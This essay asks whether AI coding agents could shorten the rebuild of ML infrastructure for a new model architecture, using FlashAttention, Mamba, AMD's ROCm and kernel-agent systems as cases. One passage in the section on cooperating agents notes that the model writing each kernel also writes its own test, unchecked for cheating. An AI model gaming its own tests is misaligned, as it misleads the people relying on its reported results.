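# Can AI coding agents shorten the rebuild of machine-learning infrastructure for a new architecture?

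## What must be rebuilt when the architecture changes

Machine-learning infrastructure is the software between the mathematics of an AI model and the chips that run it. It includes the small programs that do the arithmetic on each chip, the code that spreads a training run over thousands of chips, the pipelines that feed in data, and the servers that return responses to users. Much of it is tailored to one architecture, the mathematical design that determines which operations a model performs, in what order, and how it learns. Most large language models are versions of the transformer, an architecture from 2017 whose central operation, attention, compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the tokens before it. Engineers have spent most of a decade making that operation fast. Only part of their work would carry over to a new architecture. The rebuild is the work of writing the rest,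 which would be needed to train and run the new model at large scale as efficiently as the old one.

The length of the rebuild matters most if the new architecture is far more efficient than the transformer. Writers on AI risk use the term "computing overhang" for a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power much better than earlier ones did, as LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* explains. Because the chips would already be in place, writing the software would be one of the few remaining steps between a published idea and large numbers of very capable systems. Companies, governments and safety researchers would have that time to notice and prepare. Coding agents, which are AI models that write code, run it, read the results and revise over many steps with little human input, might remove much of that time. Whether they could cut a rebuild from years to months depends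 on what the rebuild consists of, which is easiest to see by following one operation through it.

### From an equation to a reference implementation

Suppose a paper proposes to replace attention with a running memory. For each token the model computes three short vectors, a key k, a value v and a query q, and a number g between 0 and 1. It also keeps a square table of numbers, S, and at each token does the following:

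S ← clip(g S + k vᵀ), then o = Sᵀ q

Each step fades the old table by g, adds the product of key and value, clips any entry that exceeds a fixed limit back to that limit, and uses the query to read out an answer o. Attention has to store a key and a value for every past token, whereas this table stays the same size however long the text grows, which is the promised saving. The design is invented, but only the clipping is new. The rest closely resembles linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba, which also replace the growing record with a fixed-size summary.

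A researcher can write this operation in ten lines of PyTorch, a widely used framework. A framework is a library that provides arrays of numbers, standard operations on them, and automatic calculation of the gradients needed for training. Those ten lines are the reference implementation, a simple, slow, trusted version that engineers use to check that a fast version gives the same answers.

A loose check can accept incorrect code. *KernelBench*, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab in which language models write fast GPU code, runs each candidate on five sets of random inputs and accepts outputs within a tolerance of 0.01. A few short random inputs might never push an entry of the invented table to its limit, in which case a fast version that left out the clip would pass. At the strict end, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on a heavily modified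 transformer, describes tools that can reproduce the output of hand-written code bit for bit.

The reference version will be far too slow for a large run. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab motivates its benchmark with a scenario in which a researcher finds that a promising attention mechanism runs five times slower than ordinary attention, then spends weeks writing kernels.

### How a GPU runs a kernel

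A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, or several fused together, on a GPU or other AI chip. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), quoting a textbook, describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to a block of fast memory. To run a kernel, the computer's main processor sends the GPU the program and the addresses of its data. The GPU divides the work into blocks of threads and assigns each block to a core. The threads copy their share of the data from the GPU's main memory into a small store on the core, do the arithmetic there, and write the result back. The next kernel often fetches the same numbers again.

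The copying can easily take longer than the arithmetic. Memory cells work in tens of nanoseconds while transistors switch in less than one, as SemiAnalysis points out, and memory has also improved more slowly than computation. Engineers capture the trade-off with the roofline, the highest speed a chip could reach on an operation given its arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth. The formula, as in the supercomputing course slides ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), is a minimum of two limits:

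attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved to or from memory. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A computation therefore needs roughly 295 operations per byte before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits its speed. A large matrix multiplication reaches this intensity when it processes about 300 tokens together, because the chip reuses each weight for every token. The dot product of two long vectors performs only half an operation per byte, so memory bandwidth limits it.

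The invented operation uses a table of 128 by 128 entries, at two bytes each, and performs five arithmetic steps per entry for each token, or about 82,000 steps per token. A plain kernel that fetches the table for every token and writes it back moves about 66,600 bytes per token, including the vectors. At 1.2 steps per byte, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 4 trillion steps a second, or 0.4% of its peak. A better kernel keeps the table on the core while it works through 1,000 tokens. It moves 1.09 million bytes for 82 million steps, or about 75 steps per byte, which raises the memory bandwidth limit about sixtyfold.

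The kernel then runs into another limit. The peak of 989 trillion applies to the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, and a kernel that updates table entries one at a time does not use them. Kernels for linear attention avoid this problem by regrouping the updates of many tokens into matrix multiplications. With the clip, no such regrouping gives the right answer, because the result depends on when each entry was clipped. So the closest existing kernels cannot be reused, and the kernel engineer may well ask the researcher whether the clip is worth keeping. Real designs face milder versions of this problem. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun explains why the Chinese lab MiniMax returned to ordinary attention for its M2 model after combining it with linear attention in an earlier one, and mentions that memory bandwidth limits many linear architectures even in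 training.

Much carries over at this level. The matrix multiplications that produce k, v and q are the same as in a transformer, and so are the large layers between memory steps. Someone has to write both a forward and a reverse version of the new operation, because training also runs every operation in reverse to obtain gradients. The reverse version needs the table as it stood at each token. Storing a thousand copies would bring back the memory traffic, so the kernel has to save a few and recompute the others.

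Engineers then fuse neighbouring operations, joining them so that intermediate results never leave the core. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's modified transformer would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations, and the engineers wrote fused kernels to replace most of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that most layers of a later model use only 15 kernels when the model reads a prompt and 11 when it generates a reply.

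All this effort goes into one kind of chip. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes kernels as tightly coupled to particular hardware and workloads, and therefore hard to reuse even on the same vendor's next generation of chips. A port moves working code to another chip, framework or programming language while keeping its behaviour. Translating the code is seldom enough to port a fast kernel. *KForge* (2025) describes ports between Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips as requiring a restructured algorithm, since each platform needs its own optimisations. If the 1,000-token kernel above relies on a core with room for the whole table, it needs a different plan on a chip with smaller cores. An architecture that has to run on three vendors' chips requires at least two ports.

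### What the compiler and the framework supply

A compiler could in principle avoid this work by turning the ten lines of PyTorch into a fast kernel automatically. Compilers already do this for simple chains of operations and for families of operations that their designers foresaw. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *Flex Attention* to address what they call a "software lottery", in which researchers struggle to explore an attention variant that existing kernels do not support. The tool compiles a few lines describing how the variant changes the attention scores, and inserts the result into a kernel template that experts wrote by hand. On variants that the standard hand-written kernels (FlashAttention-2) already covered, it ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times their speed. *Flashlight* (2025) generates fused kernels for arbitrary attention programs without templates, but it was tested only for running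 models, not for training them.

The running memory has no attention scores to modify, so neither tool helps much. These tools exist because fast attention depends on fusing two matrix multiplications and algebraically rewriting the step between them, and Dong and colleagues found that general compilers handle both badly. Compilers supported the technique only after a person had discovered it. Barham and Isard (2019) had already argued, in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, that compilers built around a few highly tuned kernels hold back research on anything else. Their example was the capsule network, an unusual image model. The quickest way to run it was to assemble it from operations that the frameworks already supported, which moved about a hundred times more data than necessary. Compilers have improved since, but an operation outside the families their designers foresaw still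 faces a similar loss of efficiency.

Most of the framework can be kept, because arrays, gradients for standard operations, and the code that saves and restores a model do not depend on attention. The new kernel needs an entry in the framework that links its forward and reverse versions and specifies which shapes and number formats it accepts. This work is routine but has a few pitfalls. At DeepSeek, for example, Python code that checked the inputs took tens or hundreds of microseconds at every call, a large overhead for a small kernel, until the engineers generated compiled checks that take less than one microsecond.

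### Thousands of chips and the data that feeds them

*How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes four techniques that engineers use to split most large training runs across chips. Data parallelism gives each copy of the model different text. Tensor parallelism cuts individual matrices into pieces, and pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips. Expert parallelism distributes the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of them for each token. The invented architecture could use all four with modest changes. Very long texts, which engineers also split across chips, are harder to handle. With attention, the chips can exchange keys and values and work at the same time, but with the running memory, the chip that holds the second half of a text cannot begin until the chip that holds the first half has produced its table.

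How far a change can reach, even in a model that remains a transformer, is clear from *DeepSeek-V4*. The team kept the training framework of its previous model and then had to alter it in several places:

- The new model learns with Muon, an update rule that needs the whole gradient of each matrix. The usual memory-saving scheme cuts those matrices up and scatters the pieces over many chips, so the engineers wrote a new way of assigning whole matrices to chips.
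- New connections between layers increased memory use and traffic between chips. Fused kernels, recomputation and a revised schedule held the extra time to 6.7% of a pipeline stage.
- The compressed form of attention did not fit the existing method of splitting long texts.

The Muon optimizer changes how the model learns without changing the model's operations, yet it still broke code that kernel engineers don't normally work on. The rebuild must also account for network bandwidth. For the larger V4 model, the chips can hide expert-parallel traffic behind arithmetic as long as they perform no more than 6,144 operations per byte of network bandwidth. This threshold changes with the architecture, so someone must recalculate it and adjust the schedule.

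The data pipeline changes least of all the layers. If the new model still reads tokens, the collected text, filters and tokenizer carry over, but the handling of document boundaries must change. Training code packs several short documents into one long sequence, and a transformer masks out attention between them. The new model's running memory must instead be reset to empty at each boundary, so the pipeline has to pass the boundaries to the kernel. A change of chip disrupts this layer more than a change of architecture does. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a single missing preprocessing operation can keep an entire model off a new accelerator, however little arithmetic the operation involves.

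### Serving the finished model

Serving code, which runs the trained model for users, depends heavily on how the model stores information about past tokens. A transformer stores their keys and values in a KV cache. The open-source server vLLM can process the prompt on one group of GPUs and generate the reply on another, sending the cache between them over the network. Lucchesi and Hu (2026), in *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*, extended this to models that mix attention with state-space layers. The transfer code required every layer to store blocks of the same shape, each covering a set number of tokens, but a state-space layer stores one snapshot of the whole history that isn't divided by token. They added a second index over the same memory, with its own block sizes, and a new memory layout that lets each GPU fetch only its share of a snapshot. Ordinary transformers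 run exactly as before. The extension does not support the older version of Mamba, and Lucchesi and Hu have done little testing with speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts tokens for the full model to check.

Sun lists speculative decoding as an open problem for linear attention too, along with low-precision storage of the state and prefix caching, the reuse of stored work when a conversation continues. The invented memory would run into the prefix caching problem immediately. A transformer server can cut its cache at any token and continue from there, but a server with a running table can resume only from points where it saved a copy. Designers sometimes avoid such problems by choosing an architecture that suits the software. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax's later M3 model avoids the precision and caching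 obstacles by using a sparse attention that selects blocks of ordinary, uncompressed keys and values.

### What faster coding could save

Suppose agents wrote all of this code ten times faster than people do. The project as a whole would not finish ten times sooner, because experiments and training runs take time of their own. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on parallel machines inspired, gives the overall gain:

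S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. If coding is half of the project (p = 0.5) and agents do it ten times faster (s = 10), then S = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. A two-year rebuild would take about 13 months, and it would still take 12 if coding took no time at all. Likewise, if one operation takes half of a model's running time, a kernel that runs it ten times faster makes the whole model about 1.8 times faster. The formula is only a rough guide to schedules because it assumes that the parts are done one after another, and teams do many of them at the same time.

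Opinions differ on how much of an obstacle the rebuild is. Austin and colleagues write that promising architectures routinely fail because they run inefficiently at scale or because nobody does the work to fix that. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, takes the more hopeful view that language models can produce optimised kernels in a fraction of the time human engineers need. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that the rebuild would delay a radically new kind of AI. Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate its first impressive results from superintelligence, and that researchers would already have made the algorithm fast by then, since spending a few months on speed is better than waiting a year for a training run. A commenter on the essay disputes that pace, arguing that better algorithms and enough computing power would take time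 to arrive, but this objection has little to do with kernels. Sun, who led the training of M2, thought the infrastructure problems were solvable and that evaluation was the real bottleneck. An earlier MiniMax model with mostly linear attention had looked as good as a full-attention one on the standard tests, and its weakness in multi-step reasoning became obvious only at larger scale.

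## How long rebuilds took when people wrote the code

The hope that agents could cut a rebuild from years to months assumes that rebuilds took years when people wrote the code. They did, counting from the published idea to fast software for it. The transformer appeared in 2017, and the kernel that made its attention fast appeared in 2022. But that count includes long stretches when nobody was writing the software, because few people wanted it or nobody had seen how to do it. Faster coding directly shortens only the working time, which people spend designing, writing and testing. Reported working times are roughly two to six months for a single kernel or for adding a new kind of model to existing serving software. Of the cases below, only AMD's attempt to match Nvidia's entire software stack has clearly taken years of work.

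### FlashAttention, 2017 to 2026

Attention over N tokens produces an N × N table of scores. An ordinary implementation writes this table to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax (which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one), writes the weights out, and reads them again to combine the values. Fusing these steps would avoid the traffic, but the softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, so it seems to need the whole row at once. The online softmax trick gets round this. The kernel works through the row in blocks and keeps two numbers, the largest score so far (m) and the sum of the exponentials measured relative to it (ℓ). It merges the totals from two blocks like this:

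m = max(m₁, m₂), ℓ = e^(m₁−m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m) ℓ₂

The kernel rescales its partial output in the same way and moves on to the next block. The answer is exact, and the kernel never writes the full table to main memory.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) built the trick into a single fused kernel. On a medium-sized GPT-2 model, the kernel cut memory traffic for attention from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though it did slightly more arithmetic.

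Little of this was new in 2022. Tri Dao, FlashAttention's lead author, recalled in a July 2023 Latent Space interview, *FlashAttention 2*, that Nvidia researchers had described online softmax in 2018 and that Google researchers had used it to split attention into blocks in late 2021. Kernel fusion was already a standard technique. Plenty of people had tried to speed up attention since 2017, but many approximated the result with less arithmetic. Dao had worked on such methods too, and was surprised to learn that they often ran no faster, because reading and writing memory took most of the time. So researchers wanted faster attention for most of the five years, but the field lacked someone who knew both the mathematics and the hardware. Dao put the coding itself at "a couple months writing CUDA", Nvidia's language for GPU programs. That probably understates the total work, since the team started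 from fused attention code that Nvidia had already written.

The wait also didn't stop anyone from training transformers. Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in 2.7 days with the new kernel, against 4.7 days with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's own training software, and 9.5 days with a popular library from the company Hugging Face. A well-equipped team without the kernel therefore took about 1.7 times as long as necessary to train a model of that size. The slowdown grows with the length of the text, and models of the time mostly processed short texts.

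The second version has the clearest record of working time. Nvidia released a new edition of CUTLASS, its library of building blocks for matrix kernels, in January 2023. Dao started rewriting the attention code partly as an excuse to learn the library, and published the result in July. Dao is the only author of *FlashAttention-2* (2023), so the rewrite took one expert at most six months. According to the Stanford group's announcement (Hazy Research, *FlashAttention-2*, 2023), the new version ran about twice as fast as the old one. Part of the gain came from removing operations that the matrix units cannot do, each of which takes 16 times as long as a matrix operation on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100.

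The developers then had to write another version for each new generation of chips. The speeds below are the highest they reported, in trillions of operations per second.

| Version | Published | Chip | Top speed | Share of chip's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | A100 | 124 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | 230 | 74% |
| FlashAttention-2, same code | July 2023 | H100 | 335 | 35% |
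| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

The old code ran faster on the H100 than on the A100, but it left about two-thirds of the new chip idle. Nvidia had been shipping the H100 since late 2022. Hazy Research named it as the immediate next step in July 2023, and *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) presented the H100 version a year later. According to the project's blog post, rewriting the kernel around the H100's new instructions raised its speed from about 350 TFLOPS to 540–570, and two ways of overlapping the softmax with matrix multiplication raised it to 640–660. Most of the improvement therefore came from adopting features that Nvidia had documented. Nvidia's cuDNN library and a project called ThunderKittens already used them, so H100 owners did not have to wait the full year for a faster kernel.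 A later version of *FlashAttention-3* reached 840 TFLOPS, or 85% of peak.

The next chip, the B200, required more rethinking. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, explain that Nvidia doubled the speed of matrix multiplication per core but left the unit that computes exponentials as it was. Take a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, each 128 numbers long. The two multiplications and the exponentials take this many clock cycles:

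multiplications: 4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024

exponentials: 128² / 16 = 1,024

On the H100 the multiplications would have taken 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could run at the same time and finish well before them. On the B200 a kernel has to overlap the two almost perfectly or compute some of the exponentials on other units. Zadouri and colleagues did both, using a polynomial approximation for the exponentials they moved. They also had to replace the H100's matrix instructions, which newer chips cannot run. Some of this work may not be needed for long, because Nvidia's B300 doubles the speed of the exponential unit.

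The point at which such a kernel counts as finished is a bit arbitrary. The blog post on *FlashAttention-4* appeared eight months after the first code release, and by then Nvidia's cuDNN had caught up by adopting many of the same optimisations. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, then gained another 7.3% on average across 24 test cases, although the forward pass of causal attention, in which each token looks only at earlier ones, became 1.5% slower. A new architecture needs something like the jump from 35% to 75% rather than those last few percent, and far fewer experts would be working on its operation.

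### Mamba and its successors, 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 interview, Dao said that six years of engineering on the transformer had produced ready-made libraries for splitting its training across chips. He said recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text, were much harder to run efficiently. At the time, nobody had tested these alternatives at the largest scale.

Dao and Albert Gu published Mamba in December 2023 with a fast kernel for Nvidia GPUs. This matches Byrnes's expectation that researchers make an algorithm fast before its first impressive results. Writing the kernel took time, but it caused no delay after publication.

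Basic support for Mamba followed quickly. The state-spaces page on Hugging Face lists Mamba models adapted to the company's Transformers library from 6 March 2024. The library's *v4.40.0* release notes, posted on 18 April, add Jamba, a large model from AI21 Labs that mixes Mamba and attention layers. AI21 had therefore built, trained and released a hybrid within about four and a half months of the Mamba paper, so a company that wanted the new architecture enough did not need years to train one. However, Jamba kept some attention, and loading a model in a library is much easier than making it run as efficiently as a transformer.

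Mamba-2 came out in May 2024 and changed the mathematics so that more of the work could run as matrix multiplication. NVIDIA added Mamba-2 and a similar Google design to its training software and called this a first step.

Serving took longest. On 5 December 2024, the contributor fabianlim (2024) proposed code to support Bamba, a Mamba-2 hybrid from IBM and two universities, in the open-source server vLLM. The maintainers merged it on 6 February 2025, after 78 commits. Those nine weeks include a holiday and some waiting for reviewers, but not any code fabianlim wrote beforehand. The contribution borrowed from the Jamba team's earlier code and adapted existing Mamba-2 kernels. Much of the difficulty was in making the model work with features vLLM already had. One such feature splits long prompts into chunks, and the first attempt worked only when the chunks lined up with the boundaries between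 batches.

In April 2025 the vLLM collaborator tlrmchlsmth (2025) listed eight families of Mamba-like models that the server could run and nine further tasks that were planned. Meanwhile vLLM's developers had rewritten its core, and some of the work had to be done again because the new version did not run Mamba models at first, as a user complained in the forum thread *Why V1 not support Mamba Models?*. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) announced in November, 23 months after the Mamba paper, that support for hybrids was no longer experimental. Developers of the rival server SGLang solved the prefix caching problem from the previous section without changing the kernels. According to PyTorch, SGLang saves copies of the running state alongside the ordinary cache and discards the two separately. Lucchesi and Hu's extension for splitting work between GPU groups came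 in April 2026. By then *Mamba-3* (2026) had changed the update rule again, and one of its variants is a stronger model but trains more slowly.

Active work probably filled only a small part of those two years. Individual contributions took weeks or months, and support improved as companies with many users released hybrids, among them MiniMax, Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba. vLLM could run Alibaba's Qwen3-Next almost as soon as it was released in September 2025, but that speed depended on groundwork from the previous year, which also counts as part of the rebuild.

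Low demand and slow engineering are partly linked, though. Dao described a feedback loop in which popular architectures attract better software, and better software makes them more popular. If an architecture runs badly, few people try it, and then few engineers work on making it run well. Agents might shorten the wait before this work starts, as well as the work itself, by writing decent kernels for an unpopular design before anyone has a commercial reason to pay for them. But they would not have fixed the weak multi-step reasoning at scale that led MiniMax to go back to full attention.

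### AMD's long lag behind Nvidia

AMD's difficulty was supporting an established architecture on a different chip. Its software stack, ROCm, has to do everything that Nvidia's CUDA does, for every framework and server that customers use, while Nvidia keeps adding features. Dao recalled that AMD engineers had a version of FlashAttention working in 2022, the year it came out, but a fast version was harder to get. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) write in *AMD 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that AMD took "multiple quarters" to produce its own optimised attention. AMD's engineers also had to port Mamba themselves, since its original authors supported only Nvidia.

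Some of the delay came from spending decisions. AMD launched the MI300X, its main AI chip of that generation, in December 2023. In December 2024, PyTorch's automated tests, which catch bugs each time a developer changes the framework, still did not include any MI300X chips because AMD had not wanted to pay for them. After SemiAnalysis criticised AMD's software that month, the company added the chips to the tests within four months.

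Patel and colleagues blame low pay for AMD's trouble in hiring good engineers, and estimate that the company had less than a twentieth as many GPUs as Nvidia. Nvidia also had about four million outside developers finding bugs and writing kernels for its chips, while a bug in AMD's software could go unnoticed for months. Engineers who had turned AMD down told Patel and colleagues that the work felt like porting features Nvidia had built two years earlier. This is hearsay from people who chose to work elsewhere, but it is about the closest anyone has come to estimating the overall lag.

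*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes AMD's position in July 2026, about 18 months into a serious effort to close the gap with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis had once given AMD no chance of succeeding, and now gave it "a great chance" if it solved production problems with its new server racks and a shortage of GPUs for its own developers. But AMD had just missed its target of passing 90% as many of vLLM's mandatory tests as Nvidia, after managers moved GPUs away from the team responsible. Its next chip, the MI455X, uses a different instruction set from its predecessor, so engineers must write and test new kernels while they maintain the old ones. SemiAnalysis reports more bugs to AMD than anyone else does, and its writers know the software well, but their account of AMD's internal affairs rests largely on conversations with engineers.

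AMD's work did take years, but the job was much larger than a rebuild for one new architecture. A team building a new architecture on Nvidia chips keeps the compilers, the communication libraries and most of the framework. AMD had to bring all of those up to standard at once, with too few machines.

By 2026 agents had begun to help. Shan and colleagues report that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's serving software running on AMD hardware. At AMD, though, agents worsened a shortage of GPUs for development. An engineer working on large-scale serving used to need a couple of multi-GPU machines, but can now run dozens of agents, each of which needs GPUs to test its code. AMD had less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable development capacity.

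## How an agent writes and tunes a kernel

One AMD engineer can now run dozens of agents, which all need GPUs because they work by trial and error. A kernel agent writes a version of the kernel, runs it on a real chip, checks the answers, measures the speed and tries again, often hundreds of times. Human kernel engineers follow the same cycle, which takes them days or weeks per kernel according to *KernelAgent*, a PyTorch team post about an agent system. Agents can often finish in hours. Since early 2025, though, the agents' developers have found checking kernels at least as hard as producing them.

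### The loop

The agent receives a specification, which gives the shapes of the inputs, the number format and the target chip. It also receives a reference implementation, such as the ten lines of PyTorch for the invented running memory. It then runs a loop like this one:

```
archive = [starting kernel]
while budget remains:
    parent    = pick a kernel from archive
    candidate = model writes or revises code, given the specification,
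                parent, earlier errors and profiler readings
    compile candidate
        if it fails: save the error, start the next attempt
    compare candidate with reference on many inputs
        if they differ by more than the tolerance:
            save the error, start the next attempt
    time candidate over many runs
    profile candidate on the chip
    add candidate, time and profile to archive
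retest and retime the fastest kernels; return the winner
```

The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because a GPU that adds the same numbers in a different order rounds them differently. To time a kernel, KernelAgent by default makes 25 untimed runs to warm up the chip and then 100 timed ones, while a lock keeps other workers off the GPU. The profiler reads counters on the chip that record how busy the memory and the matrix units were, and what the threads were waiting for.

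Simply asking a model for faster code achieves little. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had two rounds to optimise 11 working kernels. The overall gain was zero, and the model returned one kernel unchanged even though it ran 67 times slower than the baseline.

Tools can take up more of the loop's time than the model does. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for one run of 40 attempts at a single problem. Calls to the language model took about 21% of the time, while compiling, running and profiling took 79%. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast model would have made that run only 1.27 times faster.

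### Where the speed comes from

Suppose the task is to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices and then apply an activation function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, to every entry of the result. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates how fast an H100 could do the multiplication alone. The multiplication requires 137 billion arithmetic steps, which take about 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. At two bytes per entry, each matrix occupies 33.6 million bytes, so reading the two inputs and writing the result takes only about 0.03 milliseconds. The arithmetic therefore limits the speed.

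A separate activation kernel has almost no arithmetic to do, but it reads the whole result back from main memory and writes it out again. That adds 67 million bytes and about 0.02 milliseconds. A fused kernel avoids this. Each block of threads computes one tile of the result and holds it in registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units. It applies the activation there and writes the tile out once:

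separate kernels: 5 × 33.6 = 168 million bytes, 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16 ms

fused kernel: 3 × 33.6 = 101 million bytes, 0.14 ms

Fusion removes 40% of the memory traffic but makes the pair only 1.14 times faster, because the multiplication's speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory traffic. The gain depends heavily on the matrices' shapes. If they are 4,096 by 512 and 512 by 4,096, the multiplication needs an eighth of the arithmetic and takes 0.017 milliseconds, but its result is as large as before, so the activation still takes 0.02 milliseconds. Fusion then makes the pair about 2.2 times faster. These are ideal figures, and the saving is smaller if, without fusion, part of the result would still be in the chip's cache when the second kernel starts.

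An agent can easily find a way to fuse an activation, because each output depends on only one input entry. Fusing a softmax is harder, because the agent has to know or rediscover the online softmax trick behind FlashAttention.

Developers can also give agents a simpler language for writing kernels. Hari and colleagues at Nvidia designed one in which a single operator attaches an activation to a matrix multiplication, and a whole kernel takes 10 to 20 lines, which a compiler turns into CUTLASS code. On 59 KernelBench problems, the language raised the average speed of kernels from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 0.40 to 1.27 times that of PyTorch. Kernels from the stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 2.04 to 2.85 times PyTorch's speed, a smaller relative gain, presumably because that model could already write much of the difficult code.

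### Refinement by cooperating agents

The PyTorch team built its system in two stages. The first, described in *KernelFalcon*, aimed only for correct kernels. A language model splits a PyTorch program into groups of operations worth fusing and writes an exact specification of each group's operations, shapes and number formats. Four workers then try to implement each group in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels. The workers use different sampling temperatures, which control how varied the model's output is, and each sees only its own errors. When one kernel passes its test, an ordinary Python program stops the other workers. A final step joins the kernels and compares the combined program with the original.

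This system produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, which range from single operations to complete networks. The result is a little weaker than it sounds because the model that writes each kernel also writes its test. Triton cannot compile PyTorch operations inside a kernel, so the model cannot call them there instead of implementing them, but the PyTorch team acknowledges that the system does not check the tests for cheating.

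The second stage makes the kernels faster. One component profiles the kernel, another diagnoses the bottleneck, and a third proposes fixes suited to the chip, drawing on a database of known optimisations. Several workers then try different fixes on the fastest kernels so far. After each round, the system records whether the diagnosis was right and whether the fix helped. In one case, it enlarged two tile dimensions and deepened the pipeline to reduce the time spent waiting for memory. The kernel became 37% slower because each block needed too many registers, so the system added the combination to a list of patterns to avoid.

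PyTorch follows one kernel through the process, a matrix of 2,048 rows and about a million columns multiplied by a vector:

| Change | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Correct kernel from the first stage | 9.52 |
| Handle four rows one by one, to free registers | 6.80 |
| Reuse the vector from fast memory | 6.20 |
| Load blocks of 32 rows, with a shallower pipeline | 4.03 |
| Give every row its own program | 1.95 |

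The starting kernel used so many registers that only a few threads fitted on a core at once, too few to request data fast enough to keep the memory busy. The last change removes tiling, which is unusual for matrix code but suits this kernel because each matrix entry is used only once. When the same model (Claude Opus 4.5) worked for eight rounds without hardware readings, it never tried that design, and its fastest kernel took 3.20 milliseconds.

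Much of this nearly fivefold gain came from starting with a slow kernel. Code from PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, ran in 2.09 milliseconds, so the finished kernel was only 7% faster. It also had little room left to improve. When the kernel took 6.80 milliseconds, the profiler showed it using 25.8% of peak memory bandwidth, which implies about 90% at the final time of 1.95 milliseconds.

Over the 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench, the tuned kernels averaged 1.56 times the speed of torch.compile and beat it on 65. PyTorch also reports that they reached 89% of the roofline on an H100. That figure is the higher of the chip's arithmetic and memory utilization, so a kernel that needlessly fetched every number twice could score just as well. The system targets only forward kernels, not the backward kernels that training also needs.

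### Searching over many versions

KernelAgent keeps only a few leading kernels. Other systems keep far more and search through a tree of versions. The evaluation organisation METR built one such system for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). It runs eight attempts in parallel, and whenever one ends, it picks an earlier version based on its speed and starts another attempt from there. Most models made 300 attempts per problem, and their results were still improving at the end. Evolutionary systems work similarly but show the model several earlier kernels at once so it can combine their ideas.

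A slow kernel can be worth keeping if its structure is promising. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that stores every correct kernel in a database outside the model. A language-model controller reads the database, picks a parent kernel and gives each of several child agents one direction to try. On one problem, the best line of descent rose from 6.25 to 27.36 times the baseline's speed over 270 steps, 76 of which brought no improvement or made the kernel slower. Across all problems, however, the first 2% of candidates delivered 81% of the gain. The controller beat a conventional search formula on 35 of 38 problems in equal time, mainly because it completed 2.4 times as many correct attempts, though per attempt the two chose about equally well.

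*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system in which a single general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, makes nearly all the decisions. The agent chooses which old versions of the kernel to reread, which hardware manuals to consult, and when to test or change course. In earlier evolutionary systems, a fixed program chose which versions to build on, requested one new version and scored it. The AVO agent saves a new version only if its answers are correct and it runs at least as fast as the best version so far. When progress stalls, a supervising routine suggests new directions.

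The agent worked on an attention kernel for the B200 for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions, the fastest of which reached 1,668 trillion operations a second. On causal attention, the final kernel was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4% to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's cuDNN. On non-causal attention over shorter texts, the differences were within measurement noise.

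The largest single improvement that Chen and colleagues measured came from changing the rescaling step in online softmax. An earlier version tested at every block whether the row's maximum had changed, and skipped the rescaling if not. This saved some multiplications, but the test made threads wait for one another. The agent removed the test and let the kernel rescale every time, multiplying by one when the maximum had not changed. Removing the test also made it safe to use a faster form of memory synchronisation. Non-causal attention became 8.1% faster and causal attention 1.6% faster.

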